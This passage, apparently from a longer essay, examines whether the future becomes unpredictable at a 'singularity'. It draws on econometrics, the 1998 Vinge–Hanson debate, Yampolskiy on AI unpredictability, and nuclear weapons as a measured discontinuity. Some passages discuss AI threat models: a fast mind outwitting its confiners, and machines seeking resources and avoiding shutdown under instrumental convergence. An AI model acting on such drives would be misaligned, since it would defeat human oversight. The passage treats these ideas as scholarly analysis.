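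Lucas allowed in a footnote that technology can also make the numbers in θ drift, and suggested that a *random walk* probably describes this drift well. In a random walk, each year's value is last year's value plus a random step. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, so if the typical step is 1 unit, the typical distance is 5 units after 25 years and 10 after 100. Short-range forecasts can therefore be good even though uncertainty grows without limit as they reach further ahead. But the uncertainty grows smoothly and doesn't suddenly become total at any date.

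In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, the British econometrician David Hendry (2000) argued that unforeseen shifts in averages, rather than changed reactions, usually ruin forecasts. For example, a ferry might carry 20,000 passengers a month, with each month's figure equal to 10,000 plus half of the previous month's. If a bridge opens nearby and the 10,000 drops to 2,000, traffic falls to 12,000, then 8,000, then 6,000, and heads for 4,000. A model fitted to the old data will be 8,000 too high every month from then on. The crude rule "next month will be like this month" is also 8,000 too high at first, but then only 4,000, then 2,000, then 1,000.

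If people's habits had changed without changing the average, say to 5,000 plus three-quarters of the previous month's figure, traffic would have stayed at 20,000 and the old forecasts would have shown no lasting bias. Hendry simulated changes like this in a model economy with two variables and 120 periods, altering three of the four coefficients halfway through. Standard statistical tests found the break less than a quarter of the time. A large structural break can therefore be hard to detect and do little harm to forecasts, although it would badly mislead someone who used the model to choose a policy.

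Hendry's results matter for prediction walls because they distinguish forecasts made before a break from those made soon after it. Nobody unaware of the bridge could have forecast the ferry's collapse, but within four months a very simple rule was working again. He found that the methods that win forecasting competitions tend to adapt in this way, even when they contain no theory of what is happening.

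### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People respond to forecasts as well as to policies, and their response can change whether a forecast comes true. Popper called this the *Oedipus effect*, after the king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped to fulfil it. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Chipmakers used Moore's law as a planning target, which probably helped to keep it true. Warnings often have the opposite effect, because people act to prevent what was predicted, and the warning then looks mistaken.

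A correct public forecast can still be possible when people react to it. Suppose an epidemic will cause 90,000 cases if nobody publishes a forecast, but people take more care as the published figure rises, so the actual number is 90,000 minus half the forecast. If a forecaster ignores this reaction and publishes 90,000, only 45,000 people fall ill, but if the forecaster allows for it and publishes 60,000, then 60,000 fall ill. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both stay within the same fixed range.

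The method fails if people's reaction changes abruptly at some forecast value. Suppose people ignore any forecast of 50,000 or less, and 90,000 fall ill, but they panic at anything higher, and only 20,000 do. Then every number the forecaster could publish is wrong. A sealed forecast might still be right if the forecaster knew nobody would open it in time to react. The method also requires the forecaster to know how people will react, which is difficult for a technology nobody has used yet.

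### Accidents and small groups

Popper's argument concerns only knowledge. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought social life was unpredictable for four reasons, according to *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of his book: people invent new concepts, much as in Popper's argument; they can't guarantee their own later decisions; they hide their intentions from each other, like players in a game; and chance affects events. MacIntyre also thought that much stays predictable, including scheduled behaviour, statistical regularities and the constancy of nature.

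Individual choices can be unpredictable even when their total is predictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match. The best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal odds, so an opponent who knows your strategy still guesses right only half the time. Yet over 10,000 rounds, the opponent can be fairly sure that you will show between 4,900 and 5,100 heads.

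Accidents often cancel out like this, or matter only at one level of detail. On 9 August 1945, the crew carrying the second atomic bomb found their target, Kokura, hidden by smoke and cloud, and flew on to Nagasaki. The weather determined which city's people were bombed, but someone forecasting only which side would win the war could have ignored it.

Some chance events make similar events more likely. For example, a bag starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each time someone draws a ball at random, they return it with another of the same colour. After 1,000 draws, every number of red draws from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, whereas 1,000 coin tosses nearly always give between 450 and 550 heads. The proportion of red balls in the bag eventually settles, and the early draws largely determine where. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share will probably be between 60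 and 80 per cent.

When each user of a technology makes the next one more likely, an early lead can grow. The US Navy chose a water-cooled reactor for its submarines around 1950, which gave that design a head start, and most nuclear power stations still use a version of it. A forecaster in 1945 had little basis for predicting which design would win, but by 1970 the prediction was much easier.

When errors multiply, as on Maxwell's watershed, better measurement helps little. Suppose small errors in measuring today's weather double every two days. An error of 1 per cent swamps the forecast after about 13 days, and measuring ten times as accurately delays this by less than a week. This is the closest case to a real prediction wall, because the forecast is useful for a while and then quickly gets worse. But the limit applies to the weather on a particular day, and we can still be confident that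 next July in London will be warmer than next January.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A forecaster may know nothing about what will happen, know only that it will fall within a wide range, or know the broad outcome but not the details.

| Source of the difficulty | Kind of ignorance | What a forecaster can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered knowledge | None at all of a discovery's full content; wide uncertainty about whatever depends on it | Known physics, and trends in totals |
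| Social effects of inventions | Wide uncertainty | A list of possible uses, revised as people adopt the invention |
| Changed behaviour and shifted averages | Wide uncertainty for forecasts made before an unforeseen break | A model of how people decide, or rules that adapt after the break |
| Reactions to the forecast | Wide uncertainty if the reaction is unknown or has a jump | A self-consistent forecast, if the reaction is known and continuous |
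| Accidents that cancel out | Details only | Averages and totals |
| Accidents that build on themselves | Wide uncertainty at first | The early results |

Only the content of undiscovered knowledge is completely unpredictable, and that was as true in 1900 as in 1945. Apart from structural breaks, these difficulties are not tied to particular dates, so they can't by themselves explain why the future should become unforeseeable at one moment in history. A new technology could make them worse by speeding up change. If 50 years' worth of discoveries arrived in five, forecasting five years ahead would be about as uncertain as forecasting 50 years ahead used to be. Useful forecasts would then cover a much shorter period, but they would still become vague gradually.

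## Can we predict anything about a world with minds greater than ours?

Vinge's argument for a prediction wall depends on the claim that minds greater than ours would have aims and methods we couldn't understand however long we studied them. Faster discovery alone would only make our forecasts become vague sooner.

### From faster progress to incomprehensible minds

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described four routes to such minds: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biology. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Once greater minds exist, they take over the work of invention and progress speeds up. Designing better minds is part of that work, so each generation can build a cleverer one in less time than the last. (Vinge credited this step to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had called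 it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.)

So far the argument is only about speed, which Vinge considered the lesser part. He called a human-like mind that runs faster than ours *weakly superhuman*. At a million times our speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. That is enough time to outwit the people confining it, but a person could in principle have had any of its thoughts. A *strongly superhuman* mind would think differently. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of living as a dog would produce one human insight.

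Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Most of our thinking about society assumes separate, lasting people. If two minds merge, sign a contract and then split into three, it is unclear who is bound by the contract. Forecasters who count voters, workers or owners would have nothing stable to count. Vinge thought that even the concepts of good and evil might not apply in such a world.

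In a 2008 conversation with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. Elsewhere he contrasted the goldfish with Mark Twain, who he said would need only a day or two to make sense of the twenty-first century if a time machine brought him here. Past inventions had consequences that nobody expected but that people could understand once they were explained. Vinge thought no explanation would help us understand superhuman minds.

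Vinge offered no proof, writing in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" for what happens after the event. Our ability to predict anything about that world therefore depends on whether we would be like the goldfish or like Twain.

### Hanson's objection

In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to criticise Vinge's singularity concept. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen did, and that Vinge answered each of them. DeLong and Shalizi were asked but didn't contribute. Two weeks of open argument followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Vinge noticed that these critics mostly accepted that a machine could match a person, which his critics usually doubted, and instead attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

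Hanson denied that a creature must be baffled by any mind much greater than its own. Goldfish don't understand us, he argued, because they can't think abstractly about anything. People can, and their language is general enough to express almost any claim. Computer scientists draw a similar line between general-purpose machines, which can eventually compute anything computable, and restricted ones, which can't, no matter how fast they run. If comprehension works this way, the only big step is one that humans have already taken.

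Hanson had made a similar case that July in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998). He wrote that we can already imagine many kinds of possible minds, and work out which of them somebody might want to build and which might win in competition with the others. The details would be hard to foresee, but that is true of most forecasts. He expected our view to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it usually does, rather than stop at a sharp horizon.

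Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had even begun to find a more moderate picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, while an enormous unconscious organisation beneath it did most of the thinking. To us, such a creature might seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. When experts can't explain their hunches, we already judge them by their results.

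Hanson's argument is weak on timing, because being able to understand something eventually is not much use to a forecaster who needs the answer this week. Damien Sullivan, who agreed with Hanson, conceded in the July discussion that our understanding of a faster mind might be out of date by the time we had it, as if an old processor were trying to break codes that a much newer one changed every day.

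Sullivan argued that all sound minds can understand the same things because all general-purpose computers can compute the same things. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied in *Re: The Singularity* (1998) that this ignores the resources needed. Writing down the state of 300 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If some quantum computations need resources on that scale to simulate, no brain could follow them in detail. But Nielsen added in a follow-up that these need not be the thoughts that matter most. We can also sometimes check an answer without following how the machine got it. For example, if a quantum computer splits a large number into its prime factors, anyone can check the result by multiplying them together.

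### What insects know about people

In the September discussion with colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney reversed Vinge's kind of analogy. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything in our sense, so their failure to understand us proves little. A fairer test is whether their simple model of the world works when applied to people, and it often does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches know nothing about human society but have lived off it for thousands of years. Similarly, we might predict a few simple things about superhumans without understanding their thoughts.

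Finney shows that partial prediction is possible, but not that we could predict what we would most want to know. He chose animals that had done well and left out the dodo. The dodo had a model of the world too, but it did not include dangerous visitors, and the species died out within about a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius in 1598. An ant's model also works on most days but fails when somebody builds a road over the nest.

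### Steering towards a known destination

Bostrom objected that if the world after the singularity were totally unpredictable, we couldn't know whether an action now would make it better or worse, so we would have no reason to try to influence it. Even very little knowledge would give us a reason. If one design has a 52 per cent chance of turning out well and another has 48 per cent, we should prefer the first, even though it would turn out badly almost half the time.

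Vinge more or less accepted this. In his reply to Hanson, he wrote that if the transition was slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death. He told Orban that what people did during a transition lasting years would clearly affect the outcome. This advice makes sense only if we can tell, at least slightly better than by guessing, which actions would help. But in his slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) suggested that a transition that took less than 100 hours and gave no obvious warning might be beyond any rational planning.

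Bostrom's objection doesn't prove that the future is predictable, because we might in fact have no reason to steer. He therefore added a positive argument, which he called the *track hypothesis*. People will create the superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and its technology will let it make the world fit those values. There may be only a few values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each leads to its own end state, such as a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible, so there would be only a few likely futures.

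Even if we knew that a machine was maximising pleasure, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most, or imagine how that pleasure would feel. Bostrom conceded that in this sense superhumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

The greater difficulty is that the track hypothesis is only as reliable as our ability to give a machine the values we choose. Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could give the machine values nobody intended. He thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to make park benches was possible, though he could not imagine why anybody would choose to build it. But if builders can get the values wrong in thousands of ways, a short list of human values no longer gives a short list of outcomes.

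### Limits that no mind can break

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and argued that an event is unpredictable only if we should consider all its possible outcomes equally likely. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain of the result, but there was good reason to think that Bill Clinton would probably beat Bob Dole. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to suppose that we could make no such judgements about a world dominated by machines.

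His definition makes complete ignorance hard to express. If we divide the future into two outcomes, that humans survive or that they don't, equal odds give survival a 50 per cent chance. If we then split survival into "humans in charge" and "machines in charge", equal odds across the three outcomes give survival a two-thirds chance, though we have learned nothing. Sullivan thought that Vinge was worried instead about being unable even to imagine the possibilities. A forecaster who hasn't imagined the right outcome can't assign odds to it.

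Even so, we can rule out some possibilities. Nielsen looked for limits that apply to every mind, however clever. He accepted that we might not know what future technologies will be, but thought we could learn a good deal about what they can't do. He took examples from physics and from computer science, which has changed a great deal since he wrote.

| Nielsen's example | Basis | Position in December 2026 |
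|---|---|---|
| Nothing can send a signal faster than light | Well-tested physical theory | Stands |
| Nothing can copy an unknown quantum state | Proof from quantum mechanics, published in 1982 | Stands if quantum mechanics does |
| No algorithm can classify all topological spaces | Mathematical proof | Stands |
| No efficient algorithm solves "Succinct Circuit Value" | Mathematical proof for ordinary computers | Stands for ordinary computers |
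| P ≠ NP: some problems are easy to check but hard to solve | Conjecture, which Nielsen listed as unresolved | Still open |

Succinct Circuit Value is the problem of finding the final output of an enormous network of simple logical switches, given only a short set of rules for working out how any switch connects to the others. A few hundred symbols can describe a network with more switches than there are atoms in the universe. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the description. Nielsen overstated this result when he wrote that it covers quantum computers too. In 1998 nobody had ruled out a fast quantum method, although very few theorists expected one.

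One famous conjecture about hard problems, not among these examples, was refuted in 2026. In October an OpenAI system disproved the exponential time hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the American computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for many variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. It implied that every extra variable multiplies the work in the hardest cases by at least some fixed factor above 1. If the factor is 1.1, going from 100 variables to 400 multiplies the work by about 2.6 trillion. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives a method whose work grows more slowly than this in the long run, for any factor above 1. P versus NP was still unresolved in early December, according to *Dual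 proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, December 2026).

Someone making Nielsen's argument in 2025 might well have relied on the exponential time hypothesis, though Nielsen did not. Many experts believed the hypothesis, and many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it. Before its refutation in October 2026, that forecaster would have announced a limit on all future minds that turned out not to be established. Proven limits are much safer, but most are remote from everyday life. Nielsen called them "arguably not so interesting" and was unsure how much we could say about future politics or economies.

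Vinge recalled suggesting that superhumans could achieve any goal that a human could state and objectively measure, but he also conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals they could not achieve. He liked Nielsen's comparison with bacteria, which share the planet with us and are arguably as dominant as we are. If superhumans want different things from us, parts of human life may stay as predictable as before. Vinge suggested that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans would still be stuck here with us.

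### A surge instead of a singularity

The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that machines would match people but doubted that everything would then change within days or weeks, because a superhuman mind would still have to run experiments, raise money and persuade slower people and organisations to cooperate. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before the benefits began to show in productivity.

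Waiting for experiments could limit how much faster thinking speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for thinking and one for waiting while an experiment runs. A machine that thinks a million times faster would still need just over a month, making the project almost ten times as fast. The machine could do better by designing a shorter experiment or replacing it with a simulation, so this limit depends on how much of the waiting is unavoidable.

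Hanson used history to dispute the link between processing speed and progress. He argued that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without speeding up progress much. Finney answered that computers might be too weak to make much difference for a long time, then make a very large one once their total thinking power exceeded humanity's.

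Vinge's reply to More mostly addressed a different possibility, that machines would never match people because software gains too little from faster hardware. He responded on the speed of the transition only by referring back to his comparison with evolution. He still expected a very fast transition, but hoped for a slow one because it would be safer. If More is right, forecasters also gain time to watch what the first superhuman minds do and correct their own mistakes, though this would not help them predict further ahead today.

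### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

By mid-September 1998, Vinge was claiming only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson had few objections to the new wording and turned to timing. When Vinge declined to tie the idea to one scenario, Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle", complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

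Hanson had a point. "Completely unknowable" is a bold claim that a single good forecast would refute. "Less understandable" is much easier to believe but hard to test, because Vinge gave no way to measure understanding. It is also compatible with everything Hanson said about fog.

Vinge never entirely gave up the stronger claim. In his last contribution to the discussion, he wrote that the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or between a human and a goldfish. Those comparisons are very different, because chimpanzees can evidently anticipate some of what people will do, and no goldfish is known to do so. Keepers at a Swedish zoo found that a chimpanzee had been collecting stones in the morning to throw at visitors who came later in the day. In his 2005 slides, Vinge made the milder claim that what comes afterwards is less predictable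 than before, but in 2008 he told Orban that he was more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky accepted part of Vinge's intuition but not the prediction wall. If you play chess against someone much stronger, you can't predict their moves, because if you could, you would play as well as they do. But you can be almost sure they will win, because you expect their moves to be good.

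When one player is much stronger than the other, a spectator can predict the result of a game far more reliably than its moves. In the standard rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 per cent of the available points. But if a keen spectator guesses the stronger player's next move correctly 40 per cent of the time, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.4⁴⁰, or less than one in a quadrillion.

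In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could also make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof has a gap, because a person can predict decisions without being able to make them. Someone who has seen a machine's plan knows what it will do next, just as a student with the answer sheet knows the answers even if they can't solve the problems. Someone might also predict the machine's decisions by running a copy of it. When such help is unavailable, the argument is persuasive, but it rules out only complete and exact prediction. The same argument applies to a weak chess player watching a grandmaster, and people have always lived alongside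 others who are better than they are at something.

Yampolskiy accepted that we can still predict better than chance. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know each move it would play, but they knew its moves would be aimed at winning. Anyone who designs an agent cleverer than themselves must likewise approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Yampolskiy concluded that we can make advanced AI safer but never completely safe.

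Chess is an easy case for forecasting because the rules are fixed, everybody knows what counts as winning, and we know what the player wants. A superhuman mind in the real world might use facts that we haven't discovered, as if a chess player could make a legal move that nobody had heard of. We also might not know its aim. If two superhuman minds of about equal strength opposed each other, we couldn't predict the winner just from knowing that both were brilliant.

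The steps a machine takes may also matter more to us than the result. Suppose someone tells a very capable machine to stop a river from flooding a town. We might confidently predict that the floods will stop. But the machine could build a dam, divert the river through another town or move everyone to higher ground, and the residents would care a great deal which it chose. Yampolskiy argues more generally that there are many ways to reach any goal, and most have side effects that nobody wants.

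### Different goals, similar means

We may be able to predict some of what a mind will do even when we don't know its goal. A machine whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to make park benches both need energy, materials and computing power, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would share means like these, and Bostrom later named the idea *instrumental convergence*. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, we find a huge alien machine. We might recognise its metal pipes and superconducting cables as efficient ways to move material and electricity, and conclude that something intelligent had built it, without knowing what it was for.

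There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Imagine a machine at a fork in the road, where the left branch leads to one destination and the right branch leads to a junction with nine others. If we know nothing about the machine's goal and treat all ten destinations as equally likely, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will turn right. Having more options is useful for most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general versions of this result in 2021 for idealised agents that always choose the best course of action.

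The 90 per cent comes from the assumption that every destination is equally likely. People don't choose goals for their machines at random, and they could choose one that needs few resources, such as making a single cup of tea and then switching off. Yampolskiy goes further than the argument allows when he writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. It is safer to expect this of machines with large, open-ended aims. Even then, we could predict what they would probably collect, but not what they would do with it.

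Bostrom's boldest prediction in 1998 follows the same reasoning. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because most of the resources it could use are beyond Earth. Vinge had suggested that we see no sign of older civilisations because they have become too strange to interact with, but Bostrom thought that at least their expansion would be predictable. The lack of visible civilisations is only weak evidence for either view, because we would see a fast enough expansion only shortly before it reached us. An expansion that began 1,000 light years away and travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about ten years after we first saw it.

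## How sharp a break were nuclear weapons, and did the old trends resume?

Of the developments that people have called historical singularities, nuclear weapons have the clearest measured jump. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was about 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. These figures come from *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), a post for AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. They cover only explosive power per unit of weight, and the break is much smaller by other measures.

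### Seven thousand years of progress

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce it. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are equal to 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up doesn't count as a jump.

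When the earlier growth was exponential, the calculation uses logarithms:

g = ln(last value ÷ first value) ÷ years between them

jump in years = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ g − years since the last value

AI Impacts' full report, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), applies this to the number of kilograms of TNT that one kilogram of each explosive can replace. The series starts with gunpowder, at 0.5 around the year 800. The best chemical explosive before the bomb was hexanitrobenzene, listed at 1.85 in 1942. Effectiveness therefore grew 3.7-fold in 1,142 years, so g is about 0.00115, which means a doubling roughly every 600 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scored about 4,500, or 2,432 times the figure for hexanitrobenzene. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2,432, about 7.8, by g and subtracting the three years between 1942 and 1945 gives about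 6,800 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000.

The size of the jump in years depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. If we assume explosives improved by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the same data give a jump of about 3.8 million years. An exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder gives a little over 3,000 years. No reasonable choice makes the jump small, but a figure in years also partly reflects how slow progress was beforehand. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts the Eiffel Tower as a jump of around 10,000 years, although it was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, because the record had risen so little since the pyramids. The 2,400-fold increase is therefore a better guide to the size of the change in 1945 than the 7,000-year figure.

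The jump was so large because nuclear fuels hold far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones. TNT stores about 4.6 megajoules per kilogram. Hydrogen stores 142, the most of any chemical fuel listed in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), while uranium can release about 80 million. The weakest nuclear source on the list holds more than 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, and nothing listed falls between them. Grace adds that engineers could not have crossed this gap gradually by starting with weak nuclear bombs, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

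A reader objected to this last step, pointing out that a badly made nuclear bomb can fizzle and release no more energy than a large conventional one. This objection applies to total energy, but much less to energy per kilogram. The weapon designer Theodore Taylor wrote in 1987 that pure fission warheads had yielded as little as about 0.0005 kilotons per kilogram (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). That is still 500 times the energy per kilogram of TNT, so a weaker first bomb in 1945 would still have been an enormous jump.

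### Cost and damage

Generals and finance ministers might care more about what the energy costs than about energy per kilogram for its own sake. AI Impacts estimated this cost in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nagasaki-type bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| First nine atomic bombs, including the cost of developing them | $111,000 |
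| 3,000 American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the bomb brought no clear saving in 1945 and may have been a step backwards. The evidence is thin, as AI Impacts admits. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out casings and fuses, so they make conventional bombs look cheaper than they were. The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote: just before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot if he knew what his bomb cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The $400 figure is also rough, since some of the planned weapons were refurbished old ones. Still, $400 is about a twenty-sixth of the price of TNT, so the big improvement in cost seems to have come some time after 1945. A plot of cost alone might show nothing remarkable in 1945.

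Damage to cities is a third measure of the break. After the war, the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* estimated that doing the same harm with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of incendiary, high-explosive and fragmentation bombs at Hiroshima, and 125 bombers carrying 1,200 tons at Nagasaki.

The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT, but it did only about a seventh as much damage per unit of energy as a fleet of bombers would have done. Most of this loss of efficiency comes from geometry. A blast spreads upwards as well as outwards, so the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys a circle ten times as wide, with about 100 times the area, and much of the energy goes into the centre, where it far exceeds what is needed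 to destroy everything. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4.4 tonnes and did as much damage as more than 400 times its weight in conventional bombs. That gain was huge, but much smaller than the gain in energy, since the bomb released well over 3,000 times as much energy as an equal weight of TNT.

The United States had already shown what such fleets could do on the night of 9–10 March 1945, when its bombers burned a large part of Tokyo. The Tokyo figures below for aircraft, bombs and area are from *Perdition*, an article on the fire raids, and the death estimates are from *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014).

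| | Tokyo, March 1945 | Hiroshima, August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft dropping bombs | 279 | 1 |
| Load | 1,665 tons of incendiaries | One 4.4-tonne bomb |
| Area destroyed | 15.8 square miles | About 5 square miles |
| People killed | 80,000 to over 100,000 | 90,000 to 160,000 |
| Share of the city's people killed | Up to 2 per cent | 26 to 46 per cent |

The Tokyo and Hiroshima raids killed similar numbers, so a plot of the deadliest air raid of each year shows no jump in August 1945. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, thinks this comparison makes the bomb look less deadly than it was. Tokyo had about 5 million people and Hiroshima about 345,000. Even among the 1.5 million who lived in the parts of Tokyo under attack, the fires killed at most 7 per cent. People in Tokyo could hear hundreds of bombers coming and had hours to flee, whereas the few aircraft over Hiroshima looked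 like a weather or reconnaissance flight.

To compare the two weapons on equal terms, Wellerstein estimated what the Hiroshima bomb would have done to Tokyo. He took a 1940 population map, drew rings around two possible aiming points a kilometre apart, and applied the death rates recorded at each distance in Hiroshima. The bomb would have killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people at one point and between 267,000 and 381,000 at the other. That is two to four times the toll of the fire raid, from about a third of the destroyed area. The estimate ignores differences in buildings, time of day and the spread of fire, so it could be off by a fair amount. But even the highest figure is a multiple of about four, which is a very different kind of break from a multiple of 2,400.

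The bomb greatly reduced the number of aircraft needed to destroy a city. A country that could risk losing only a few bombers could now do it, and a country with hundreds of atomic bombs could destroy hundreds of cities in a day. For strategists, the quantity that changed most was therefore the damage one side could do before the other had time to respond, and nobody has a good long-run data series for it.

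### Fifteen years of doubling, then a halt

The energy per weight of explosives did not soon return to its old growth rate after 1945. It rose from 4,500 times that of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times in 1960, doubling about every year and a half, compared with every 600 years before the war. For anyone who already knew about Hiroshima, this continued growth was the more surprising part of the break. Designers had plenty to improve because the first bombs were very inefficient. Less than a kilogram of the 64 kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split, and most of the Nagasaki bomb's weight was conventional explosive, metal casing and other apparatus. Designers also learned to use fusion, which releases about three times as much energy per kilogram of fuel as fission.

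Then progress stopped. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the weapons still in the American stockpile yield between 0.1 and 3 kilotons per kilogram, while Taylor put the highest figure anyone had achieved at about 6. Taylor thought this was probably close to the practical limit, because a bomb blows itself apart before all its fuel can react. American weapon designers were more optimistic in 1962, when they believed they could build a 50-megaton (50,000-kiloton) bomb weighing about 4,500 kilograms, or 11 kilotons per kilogram, but nobody built it. The armed forces wanted warheads small enough to put several on one missile, and small warheads tend to be less efficient.

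So this series levelled off at a value that the pre-war trend would have taken about 13,000 years to reach. Neither its level nor its growth in the 1950s fits the old trend. Since the 1960s its growth has been about zero, close to the old rate of 0.11 per cent a year, so the growth rate has arguably reverted even though the level has not.

The yield of the largest explosion followed a similar path. The test in New Mexico in July 1945 yielded about 20 kilotons. American tests reached 10.4 megatons in 1952 and 15 megatons in 1954, and in October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, later nicknamed the Tsar Bomba. The record had risen 2,500-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 17 months. An analyst who extended this trend to 1975 would have expected bombs of nearly 50,000 megatons.

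No country has tested a larger bomb since, although the Soviet designers could have doubled the yield of that one. The cube-root rule made giant bombs a poor use of weight, because ten 100-kiloton warheads spread over a target destroy about twice the area of a single megaton bomb. Missiles also became more accurate, so they no longer needed large yields to make up for wide misses. Weapons in service then became much less powerful. The most powerful American bomb of the 1960s yielded 25 megatons. After the United States dismantled the last of its 9-megaton bombs in 2011, its largest remaining weapon yielded 1.2 megatons.

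The size of the original jump in yield depends on the comparison. The first atomic bomb, tested in New Mexico, was about 3,000 times as powerful as the heaviest conventional bomb of the Second World War, which exploded with the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT. But it was only about seven times as powerful as the largest explosion people had previously caused, which was an accident. In 1917 a munitions ship blew up in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, with a force of nearly 3 kilotons.

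### Seventy thousand warheads, then twelve thousand

The number of nuclear warheads had no pre-war trend to return to. The world had a handful at the end of 1945 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. The number then fell as the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to limit their forces and scrapped old weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), counting for the Federation of American Scientists, put the total at about 12,187, roughly a sixth of the peak and close to the number in 1959.

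The number of warheads that armed forces could use, however, has been rising. About 9,745 of the warheads are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantling. *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, reports that the usable number rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons, and SIPRI expects new warheads to outpace this work soon. The total has fallen a long way, but it's too early to say that it has settled. A forecaster who in 2016 extended the decline of the previous 30 years would have got the direction wrong for usable warheads.

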